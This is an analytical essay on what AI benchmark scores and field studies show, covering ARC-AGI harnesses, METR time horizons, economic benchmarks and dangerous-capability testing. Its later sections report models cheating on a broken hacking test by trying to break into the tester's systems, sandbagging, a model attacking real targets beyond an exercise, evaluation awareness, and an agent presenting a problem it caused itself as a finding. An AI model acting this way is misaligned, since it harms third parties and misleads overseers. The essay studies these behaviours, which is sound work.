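The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, points out that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The best adapter run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

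News reports often compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the 7.8 per cent that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in July. Constantin notes that the July score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is between 7.8 and 62.7 per cent. That is still about an eightfold improvement in two months.

OpenAI had complained about the standard harness before Astra came out. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), two OpenAI staff members describe their surprise that a model that had solved open problems in mathematics could hardly play these games. They found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 had access to its past moves and some brief notes, but not to the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest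 part.

OpenAI turned on two settings it already used in its own products. One kept the model's reasoning, and the other summarised old material instead of deleting it. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

Zeng and colleagues raised the score much further with a software harness called Schema, in which the model writes a game's rules as a computer program, checks the program against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. With Schema, GPT-5.6 scored 95.35 per cent on the same public games. Part of this gain came because they reran every game on which the model scored below 80, with more reasoning, and kept the better result. Even so, the same model has scored 13, 38 and 95 per cent on the same set of games.

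Chollet responded to OpenAI with a rule about which harnesses are fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts general settings that are available to every customer and were not developed for the benchmark, but rejects harnesses that were built to solve it or contain knowledge of its format. OpenAI's two settings pass, but Schema would presumably fail, since it was designed for games of this kind.

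This rule seems sensible. If a person writes software that tells the model how to approach a type of game, some of the credit belongs to that person, as it did with Evans's program for geometric puzzles. A setting that lets a model remember its own reasoning adds no knowledge of the game. The standard harness is still useful for comparing companies, because it runs all their models the same way, but it can change how the models rank. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points in the standard harness and loses to it by 2 in the adapter.

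Anyone who applies the tests-only criterion therefore has to define what counts as the machine before asking whether it beats humans. The most natural candidate is the system that customers use, which keeps its reasoning. But the adapter preserves memory only within a game, so a score of 100 per cent with it doesn't show that GPT-6.2 would retain what it learns today until next week.

### Who the humans were

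The human baseline for ARC-AGI has changed from one version to the next. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the baseline for ARC-AGI-1's private puzzles came from two people, who scored 97 and 98 per cent and between them solved every puzzle. Their results show that the puzzles can be solved, but two people are too few to show how well people in general would do.

For ARC-AGI-2, between two and ten members of the public tried each puzzle, and the foundation kept only puzzles that at least two of them had solved. It can therefore say that humans solve 100 per cent of the benchmark, but this doesn't make every puzzle easy. Suppose that only one person in five can solve a certain puzzle and ten people try it. The chance that at least two succeed is

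1 − 0.8^10 − 10 × 0.2 × 0.8^9 = 0.62

A puzzle that four out of five people fail would have a 62 per cent chance of getting into a benchmark on which humans score 100 per cent. This helps to explain why the average tester scored only 66 per cent.

The human study for ARC-AGI-3 was much larger, with 458 participants and 135 games, according to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*. People can solve every game, but not everyone does so efficiently. OpenAI used the official play records to estimate that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games. OpenAI had an interest in a low figure, since its model had just scored 38 per cent, but the records are open for others to check.

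If the estimate is about right, Astra's 62.7 per cent in the standard harness was probably better than an average person's score. The comparison is rough because Astra played the semi-private games, which may be harder than the public ones. GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 per cent on the semi-private games and 13.3 per cent on the public ones. In a more direct comparison, ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96 per cent of levels.

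Under the literal criterion, 96 per cent might not be enough. If each level counts as a test, Astra also has to match or beat the human figure on the other 4 per cent. If the whole benchmark counts as one test, Astra won easily. The wording of the criterion allows either reading, and the same problem arises for any test with parts.

Counting actions may also be unfair to people. A person at a keyboard can learn what a button does by pressing it a few times, and each extra press takes almost no effort. A machine that reasons at length before each move will use fewer actions, though it may do far more work per game. People might still win by another measure, such as energy or money spent per game.

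### Choosing tests because machines fail them

A benchmark that contains only tasks that are hard for machines can make them look worse than they are. Suppose a model can solve 900 of 1,000 puzzles that people find easy, and a benchmark-maker keeps only the 100 it fails. The model scores zero on the new benchmark. Another company then releases a model that also solves 900 of the 1,000, but its failures are unrelated to the first model's, so on average it will solve 90 of the 100. The top score rises from 0 to 90 per cent, although the new model is no better than the first.

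Real models tend to fail the same puzzles, so the effect should be smaller in practice. The effect also can't explain the early results on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that two newer models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, scored just 0.43 and 0.18 per cent. They should have done much better straight away if the games had been hard only for the models available when the foundation designed them. The gap between people and machines was real, although the standard harness probably exaggerated it.

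These low scores did not show how much else machines were unable to do. A team that searches for tasks machines fail may find 135 games whether such tasks are rare or common, because the number it finds depends largely on how hard it looks. To estimate how common these tasks are, researchers would also have to count the ideas that the team tried and discarded because machines could already do them.

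The foundation also does not look for tasks that machines do easily and people can't do at all, because its purpose is to find what machines still lack. The series can therefore show that a gap has closed, but not how far machines have moved ahead elsewhere. For example, a model's score would not rise if it proved a theorem that mathematicians had failed to prove for a century.

On the other hand, passing such a test should raise our confidence in a machine more than another good exam result would, by the Bayesian argument about Legg's team of searchers. The foundation's staff are skilled searchers who spent years looking for weaknesses, so a machine that succeeds on the tasks they found has overcome some of the best objections to it.

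A high score should count as weaker evidence of general intelligence if developers built the system for the test. Many people do this for ARC-AGI because it is famous and offers large prizes. The Decoder describes a system from the company Poetiq that has a language model write a program for each puzzle, runs the program, corrects its errors and combines several attempts. When somebody objected that this might not transfer to real work, Poetiq replied that the solver was specialised but the broader system behind it was meant for general use. Much smaller systems can also do fairly well. Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard in 2026. That is more than the previous year's winner scored on the private puzzles, and a model of that size is unlikely to be much use for anything else.

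Astra is clearly not a system of this kind, since people use it for a great variety of work. But it is harder to judge how well it does that work than how well it plays the games. OpenAI's definition of AGI refers to economically valuable work, and its benchmark GDPval has models produce things that professionals make in their jobs, such as reports and spreadsheets. EconoTimes (2026) reported in October that OpenAI had published no GDPval result for Astra. Marcus expects Astra to be best where a computer can check the answer and to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. A computer can check success in the games, because a level is either complete or not.

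### Moving the goalposts, or looking for the remaining gap

People have been replacing tests of machine intelligence for a long time. Many once thought a machine would need real intelligence to play chess well. After Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people mostly stopped using chess as a test. AI enthusiasts often complain that this moves the goalposts, and that people will call any ability unintelligent as soon as a machine has it.

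But Deep Blue's win also showed that chess requires less general ability than people had thought, because Deep Blue won by searching through millions of positions a second and could do nothing else. Choosing a better test after learning this isn't moving the goalposts, unless people had promised to accept a win at chess as proof of general intelligence.

Whether the ARC Prize Foundation is moving the goalposts depends on what it said a pass would mean. Its critics have some grounds for complaint. It put "AGI" in the benchmark's name, and when it published the human results for ARC-AGI-3 it wrote, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." A reader could easily conclude that a machine that matched those results would be an AGI.

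The foundation's staff had nevertheless denied this before any machine came close. Lukas Donkers, the first game developer to work on ARC-AGI-3, said in Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI* that "if ARC-AGI-3 gets saturated, it doesn't mean we have AGI". Plans for a fourth version also predated Astra's success. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* mentioned that the team was already working on ARC-AGI-4, when the best model it discussed had scored only 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation says the series measures the "residual gap" between present AI and AGI. Such a test has to change as machines acquire the abilities they lack.

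Its position is consistent, because failing a test that people find easy shows that a machine lacks something people have, while passing shows only that it doesn't lack that particular thing. Kamradt's observational definition also requires looking for another such test.

The weakness is that the search has no agreed end. If the foundation finds a new gap every year, it can keep saying that AGI hasn't arrived, even if each gap is smaller and stranger than the last. It could answer the charge of moving the goalposts by announcing in advance what result would end the search. For example, it might agree to accept that AGI has arrived if a well-funded team fails for a year to find any task that most adults can do and the best machines can't. It could also publish how many ideas the team discarded for each one that worked. A rise in that number would be good evidence that the gap is shrinking,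 and it wouldn't depend on any one benchmark score.

ARC-AGI-4 may be harder to defend. Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to launch it in the first quarter of 2027 and wants it to test the ability to invent new ideas, not just use known ones. The same announcement mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude, so machines can already contribute to discoveries far beyond most people. If ARC-AGI-4 requires small inventions that ordinary adults make easily, such as a new game for bored children with only a ball and a wall, it will still compare machines with ordinary people. If it requires ideas that only exceptional people have, machines will have to beat those people instead. Most people would then fail the test too, so a machine's failure would no longer be a reason to deny that it is generally intelligent.

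## Experiments and field studies: do scores hold beyond the test?

When machines score high on ARC-AGI, its makers write a harder test. Other researchers check what a high score means by changing the questions while keeping the skill they require, or by comparing the score with how well the machine works outside the test.

### Changing the questions

In a school maths test, students might have to work out how many apples Priya picked if she picked 40 on Monday and twice as many on Tuesday. The answer is 120. To find out whether a model worked this out or remembered it, a researcher can change 40 to 35, which makes the answer 105. The researcher can also add an irrelevant fact, such as that six of Tuesday's apples were small. The answer is still 120, but a model that has learned to use every number in a question may subtract the six and answer 114. Or the researcher can write new questions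 of similar difficulty, such as one about a baker's loaves, and compare the model's scores on the new and old questions.

Even a modest drop can be a sign of a lot of memorisation. Suppose a model remembers the answers to a share m of the published questions and works out the rest with accuracy s. It scores m + (1 − m)s on the published questions and s on the rewritten ones. If these scores are 95 and 80 per cent, then

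m = (0.95 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80) = 75 per cent

This assumes the rewritten questions are no harder than the originals. The researcher has to choose the new numbers carefully, because doubling 3,847 is harder than doubling 40.

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), researchers at Apple turned school maths questions into templates and generated many versions of each. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, reports that models' scores in this experiment varied noticeably when only the numbers changed, and that adding one irrelevant clause could lower them by up to 65 per cent.

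Roig also describes a test in which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave GPT-4 problems from Codeforces, a website for programming contests. GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems published before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy problems published later. Developers could make such checks less necessary by reporting how much their training data overlaps with the tests. As of October 2024, they had done so for only 9 of 30 prominent models.

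These models are now very old. Roig tested somewhat newer ones on office tasks with randomised contents. For example, the software fills a database with invented customers and orders, and the model has to calculate total sales. The names and numbers change every time, so memorising an answer doesn't help. Among 35 set-ups, newer Llama 4 and Qwen 3 models did not always beat their predecessors, although they usually score higher on ordinary benchmarks. But Roig works for the company that makes this test, and nearly all the models were open, many of them small. Roig changed the kind of task as well as randomising it, so memorisation may not explain the difference.

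ARC-AGI's unpublished puzzles are a better guide to the leading systems of 2026. The questions are new, though the format is familiar, so memorised answers can't explain near-perfect scores on them.

If a score holds up after such changes, that rules out one way of winning without the skill. It doesn't show that the skill is broad, because every version of Priya's question is still school arithmetic. Applying the tests-only criterion also requires human scores on the altered questions, since irrelevant facts distract people too. A machine that falls from 95 to 80 per cent still beats people if they fall from 90 to 70.

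### Right answers from the wrong rule

A model can also get fresh questions right by following a rule that the tester didn't intend. In *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025), Claas Beger, Melanie Mitchell and colleagues looked for such rules using ConceptARC, a set of simple ARC-AGI-style puzzles sorted by concepts such as "inside and outside". Each model had to give both the answer and the rule it had found.

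Suppose the intended rule is to delete the highest shape in the grid. In the text version of the puzzle, numbers stand for colours, and the highest shape happens to have the lowest number in every example. A model might delete the shape with the lowest number and get the right answer without any idea of height.

Mitchell's group found that some models matched human accuracy when the puzzles came as text, but stated the intended concept considerably less often than people did. When the puzzles came as pictures, accuracy fell sharply, but the models often stated the right rule and then failed to draw the answer. Accuracy alone therefore overstated how well the models identified the concepts in text and understated it in pictures.

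The stated rule is imperfect evidence, because a model may solve a puzzle in one way and describe another. An unintended rule isn't exactly a mistake if it fits all the examples, as "grue" fits every emerald examined so far. A puzzle in which the intended and unintended rules give different answers can show which one the model follows. A defender of the tests-only criterion could fairly call this one more test, but somebody has to suspect the unintended rule before they can write the puzzle.

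*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), by Marina Mancoridis, Keyon Vafa and colleagues, explains why a good score may show less about a machine than about a person. A short exam works for people because they misunderstand a concept in a limited number of ways. Suppose people understand "ABAB rhyme scheme" either correctly or in one of two common mistaken ways. Two well-chosen questions might be enough to rule out both mistakes, so a person who answers them correctly understands the concept. But if a machine can misunderstand the concept in a way that no person would, it may answer both questions correctly and still not understand it.

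One study tested seven models on concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models nearly always defined a concept correctly, but often failed to recognise examples of it, write new ones or edit existing ones to fit. In one case, a model correctly explains the ABAB rhyme scheme, then fills in the missing word of an ABAB poem with one that doesn't rhyme. When asked, it agrees that the word doesn't rhyme.

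There are two fair objections to this study. Many students can define the sunk cost fallacy and then miss an instance of it, so comparing models with people requires human scores on the same tasks, not just an assumption about how people misunderstand concepts. Most of the models also answered without the lengthy reasoning that leading models now use. However many errors the models made, it is still logically possible that a test long enough to catch every human misunderstanding is too short to catch a machine's.

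### Stating what a score should measure

Critics and defenders of such studies partly disagree about what being able to do something means. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, argue that testers should say what they mean before they interpret a score. Simply reporting average accuracy already assumes a theory, in which

score = ability + random error

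and every question is equally informative. The assumption of random error is reasonable for people, whose bad luck on one question tends to cancel out good luck on another. Machines also make systematic errors that depend on how testers word the questions, set up the model and begin the conversation. Most benchmarks include only one wording of each question, and the same people write all of them, so the effects of wording may not cancel out.

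Another theory treats ability as a set of skills. To work out 3 + 4 − 1, you need both addition and subtraction. Someone with both may slip, and someone without them may guess. Suppose the chance of a slip is 10 per cent and the chance of a lucky guess is 20 per cent. If you thought it equally likely that a student had the skills or lacked them, a correct answer should raise your confidence to

0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) = 82 per cent

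Now suppose a machine without the skills has a shortcut that gives the right answer 80 per cent of the time. The same correct answer should raise your confidence only to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8), or 53 per cent.

Jo and Wilson compared four such theories using seven open models and eight tasks, each in several wordings. Average accuracy and a measure that accounts for question difficulty ranked the models in broadly the same order. But the two methods that estimate separate skills produced different scores for social reasoning from the same answers. The models were bad at recommending films, and one method could account for this only through a low social reasoning score. The other could also attribute it to a lack of world knowledge, and it gave the models a much higher score for social reasoning.

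They also consider the view that a benchmark only has to predict how well a system works in practice. This is a serious alternative, since an employer who knows that a score predicts good work has little need for a theory of what the score measures. But this view supports defining general intelligence as beating humans on every test only if machines' scores predict how well they work.

### Time horizons

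METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, relates test results to work by asking how long each task takes a person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, published by METR, defines a model's 50 per cent *time horizon* as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it, which is usually much longer than the model takes.

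METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each model six attempts at each task and fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, h is the 50 per cent horizon and b reflects how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

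In 2025 GPT-5 had a 50 per cent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but, as *tdko's Shortform* notes, an 80 per cent horizon of only 25 minutes. These two points give b = 0.81. On the same curve GPT-5 would complete about 26 per cent of eight-hour tasks, and would be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks that take a person about half a minute. METR doesn't report a 99 per cent horizon because it would need many more short tasks to measure one accurately.

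By November 2026 the longest 50 per cent horizon had risen to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempted the same ones.

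The horizon is still much shorter at higher reliability. GPT-5's was about five times shorter at 80 per cent reliability than at 50. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50 per cent and just over an hour at 80, a ratio of about 14. If the ratio for the newest models falls in this range, a horizon of 27 hours at 50 per cent would correspond to between two and five hours at 80.

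The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons are. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains that in March the measure depended on about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and that the true horizon could often be half or double the estimate. The uncertainty was greater for the best models. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) put Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

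The human times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the horizons could change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if these times had a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

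METR warns against reading an eight-hour horizon as the ability to do a day's work. Most of its tasks are in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it expects horizons in other kinds of work to differ enormously. The human times come from people who, like new hires, know nothing about the project, so someone familiar with it would often be faster. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. When METR judged the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically, the models did substantially worse.

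METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. When models designed new tests of AI systems, METR's staff thought the designs were borderline useful at best. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Time horizons are good evidence that models can handle increasingly long tasks, but weak evidence about how many kinds of task they can handle. For example, a machine could have a time horizon of a year in programming and still be unable to run a meeting.

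### Work that nobody wrote as a test

AI companies can test their models on their own staff's work. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its researchers were running more experiments and using coding agents throughout the day, though people still chose which ideas to pursue.

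Two months later the company published more detailed results in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents working without human help completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks related to running finished models.

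These results don't necessarily contradict the claim about the intern. A system may complete some tasks that take days, especially when a person has defined them well and gives directions, and still fail half of the shorter ones when it works alone. But the results suggest a 50 per cent horizon of roughly two to four hours on OpenAI's own work, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds an even larger gap at 80 per cent success. Naam estimates that horizons based on benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

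The direction of this result is credible, but its size is doubtful. Naam compared the companies' figures with benchmark horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's general index, rather than with METR's measurements of the same models, and the extrapolated horizons seem too high. Naam estimates the best models' 80 per cent horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September, almost as long as the 50 per cent horizon that METR measured in November. Also, test-makers try to include only tasks that somebody can do, whereas some tasks inside a company may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses.

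Epoch AI tried to automate some of its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Staff marked the results against the standards they apply to one another. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of these standards on average. Epoch AI would still have rejected or sent back the work on every task.

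The models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch AI's house style but produced a badly cluttered chart, while a human designer drew a simple one. In a pilot experiment, Astra set too low a limit on how much the models it was testing could write, so 22 per cent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported this as an important finding about the models, although its own set-up had caused the problem.

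This second mistake made the conclusion unreliable, however well Astra had done the rest. A score of 65 per cent can therefore mislead in the same way as an average over abilities. If one essential part is wrong, somebody has to find it and redo it.

In November Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met its standard for employees. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on Epoch AI's general index, so a model can lead on benchmarks and still fall short of one small organisation's standard for its work.

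But Epoch AI had removed one task, making a basic chart, from its original set because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. The organisation now partly automates that task. As with ARC-AGI, leaving out tasks that models can do makes the models look worse. The results therefore show that models can't yet replace Epoch AI's staff, but they don't show what share of the work models could take over.

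### Trials of AI help

Another way to measure a model's value at work is to see how much it helps people. In a trial that METR published in July 2025, 16 experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI, although they believed afterwards that it had made them about 20 per cent faster. The models they used did well on coding benchmarks, so in this case high test scores didn't predict usefulness at work.

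Models have improved a great deal since then. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR gave people eight hours to make a language model's training script run faster, and randomly assigned them to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus 4.6 group did in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

This pilot is good evidence that newer models with higher scores can also be more useful, at least on tasks like this one. It doesn't show whether AI now helps experienced programmers on their own projects, because nobody worked without AI and everyone did the same task. The task also had an easily measured result, the script's running time.

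Randomised trials are the best way to find out whether AI makes people work faster, but they are less informative about general intelligence. A tool such as a spreadsheet can make an accountant much faster without being intelligent, and a highly intelligent assistant might slow an expert down if explaining the task took longer than doing it.

### Do economic benchmarks add anything?

Field studies take a lot of time and money, so companies also use benchmarks that imitate paid work. In *One Capability or Many?* (August 2026), Louis Zhu asks whether four of these "economic" benchmarks measure anything that ordinary ones don't. One is OpenAI's GDPval, the test of professional work for which OpenAI had published no Astra result. The other three test agents that use tools, for example to help a bank's customers.

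The data come from a public leaderboard as of 6 July 2026. Zhu treated the same model at two levels of reasoning effort as two entries. Of the 548 entries, only 96 had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study, so the main results depend on those 96.

Zhu applied two tests. In the structural test, Zhu checked whether the economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. After removing the effect of release date from every score, Zhu counted only factors that explained more variance than would be expected in random data of the same size. Only one factor passed, and all the benchmarks shared it, so by this test the economic benchmarks do not measure a separate ability.

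In the predictive test, Zhu hid the scores on one economic benchmark and predicted them from the other eleven, using either a model's average score or three factors. The average explained 77 per cent of the variance in the hidden scores and the three factors explained 81 per cent, so by this test a single number omits some information that helps predict performance. Using three factors reduced the squared error by 0.037, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.019 to 0.055.

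The results conflict partly because the structural test is much stricter. A second factor counted only if its *eigenvalue*, a measure of how much variance it explains, reached about 1.57. Its eigenvalue was 0.91 before the adjustment for release date. A factor that small can still improve predictions slightly.

The predictive result isn't entirely secure. Zhu found it with linear methods, which predicted best, but it reversed with methods based on decision trees. More importantly, using three factors also improved predictions for the eight ordinary benchmarks, by slightly more on average. So the gain shows that the whole set has more than one dimension, not that economic benchmarks measure something special.

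Both tests also compare benchmark scores only with other benchmark scores. They show that a model's other scores largely predict its GDPval score, but not that a good GDPval score predicts good work.

### Proving what nobody had proved

All these studies test whether machines can do what people already do. In autumn 2026, AI systems solved problems that nobody had solved before. On 6 October, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the most important open problems in theoretical computer science. Levent Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, produced with Claude, followed a month later. That problem, which concerns the pattern of the prime numbers, had been open since 1859.

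The Unique Games Conjecture has implications for problems such as dividing party guests between two rooms so that as many pairs of enemies as possible are apart. A fast method already guarantees at least 87.8 per cent of the maximum. If the conjecture is true, guaranteeing any more is *NP-hard*, which means that a fast way to do it would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that seem to have none. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI also released a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, told him that the AI had invented a completely new construction.

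Such proofs avoid most of the problems with tests. The model could not have memorised the answer, because none existed. It also could not have succeeded by luck or by exploiting a flaw in the marking, since a proof is correct only if every step is. It doesn't matter whether the model followed the reasoning it wrote down, because the proof is correct either way. These proofs leave little reason to doubt that machines can do original intellectual work in mathematics.

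Famous successes could still mislead if nobody counted the failures. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), a post by djbinder on the forum LessWrong, avoids this by starting from a list of open problems, ranked by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and machines had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so AI isn't just good at finding counterexamples.

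This is much broader than Deep Blue's success at chess, because mathematicians have to find ideas in one area that work in another and often invent new concepts. But in mathematics, as in chess, a computer can check success. Developers can let a model attempt millions of problems and reward it for each right answer. According to Newsroom America, this kind of training has driven progress in maths and coding, but it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction.

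We would expect a person who proved the Riemann hypothesis to be able to learn to draw a clear chart, but we can't safely assume the same of a machine. In the same month that OpenAI released its proof, Epoch AI found that the best available models couldn't make a chart as good as one by Epoch's own designer. Different systems produced the proofs and the charts, so this isn't a direct comparison, but it suggests that success at the hardest mathematics doesn't guarantee success at easier work that requires judgment.

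Under the tests-only criterion, one loss to a graphic designer would outweigh the proof of a famous theorem. Someone who treats tests as evidence should give the proof much more weight. Researchers could test directly how far the ability extends by giving a system that has produced such a proof hard problems in fields where no computer can check the answer, such as planning a research programme or judging a philosophical argument. Experts could then compare its work with that of leading people in each field, without knowing which was which.

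## Dangerous capabilities: what passing or failing a battery shows

When developers test whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into a bank's computers, they hope it will fail. A failure reassures them only if it shows that the model can't do the task. The tests-only criterion also works only if a failure shows inability, because under it a single loss to humans proves that a machine lacks general intelligence.

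### Why a failure shows less than a success

If a model breaks into a locked file during a test and the testers have ruled out cheating, it can evidently break into such files under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the skill. But the testers may have given it poor instructions or too little time, the harness may have discarded its notes, or the model may have failed on purpose.

Suppose the testers think it equally likely that the model has the skill or lacks it. With the skill it would pass 60 per cent of the time, because their set-up is imperfect. Without the skill it would pass 1 per cent of the time by luck. After a pass, the probability that it has the skill is

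0.6/(0.6 + 0.01) = 98 per cent

After a failure, the probability is

0.4/(0.4 + 0.99) = 29 per cent

If the model fails in three different set-ups, and their faults are unrelated, the probability falls to about 6 per cent. But if it fails every time for the same reason, such as a harness that always deletes the model's notes, the attempts after the first don't lower the probability any further. GPT-5.6's first ARC-AGI-3 score was far below what it could do because the harness discarded its reasoning.

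Passing a test is good evidence of a capability only if the test is well made. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) mentions an airline-booking benchmark on which agents that did nothing passed 38 per cent of the tasks. Models also cheat. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) once misconfigured a hacking test, which made it impossible to solve. The model being tested wrote a program, ran it on an outside internet service and tried to get into AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert. AISI treats the amount of cheating it detects as a minimum because its monitor may miss some.

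Deliberate underperformance is called *sandbagging*. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), by the law firm CMS, summarises AISI's findings from December 2025. Some models could sandbag when told to, but AISI had no evidence that any did so spontaneously. That month AISI also published a comparison of ten ways to detect sandbagging. Such comparisons give some idea of how often testers would find an ability that a model was hiding, and so of how strongly a failed test suggests that the model lacks the ability.

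The "only if" half of the tests-only criterion therefore relies on the weaker kind of evidence. Before concluding from one loss that a machine isn't generally intelligent, people should check that it was trying and had a fair chance to win.

### What a system can do and what it tends to do

A learner who keeps to the speed limit throughout a driving test has shown that they can, but they may still speed later when they are late for work. Psychologists call what people can do when they try their hardest *maximal performance*, and what they usually do *typical performance*. Intelligence tests measure maximal performance, while personality questionnaires try to measure typical performance.

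*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar distinction in the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. A *capability* is something a model can do, and a *propensity* is something it is likely to do in certain situations. The code also considers *affordances*, the opportunities that a model's surroundings give it. A model that can write convincing lies might rarely do so unless asked, and it can do more harm if it has an email account.

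A test of capability can reveal a propensity by accident. In July 2026 AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required retrieving a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the internet connection on, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

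In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues repeated the exercise in simulations. Mythos 5 often concluded that its targets were part of the simulation, but gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if the researchers asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser extent.

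Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a problem even if the model thought its targets were simulated. This seems right. Shooting people in a video game doesn't make anyone a murderer, but that comparison defends the model only if it had good reason to believe it was in a game.

Typical performance is hard to measure when the test-taker knows about the test. Drivers, for example, slow down for speed cameras. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases, a model tested before its release considered that it might be in an evaluation of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend.

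This doesn't show that suspecting a test made the model behave any better. If a model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, its results are still informative, but developers have to check that it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs that awareness of testing had influenced a choice in 43 per cent of its audits of Mythos 5.2. Anthropic did not report whether this made the model's behaviour look better or worse, or by how much.

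A model's awareness that it is being tested matters less in capability tests, because testers want to see its best performance. It becomes a problem only if it leads the model to underperform deliberately.

### Does danger follow general ability?

If more capable models were always more dangerous, a measure of general ability could also serve as a measure of danger. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) studied how the two are related. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve ordinary benchmarks and extracted the first principal component, which explained 71 per cent of the variance. They used each model's position on this component as its general capability score.

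They then compared the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each of many safety benchmarks, using Spearman's rank correlation. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and there are n models, the correlation is

1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for capability and 5, 4, 2, 3 and 1 for safety. The squares of the differences are 16, 4, 1, 1 and 16, which add up to 38. The rank correlation is 1 − 228/120, or −0.9, so the more capable models are generally less safe.

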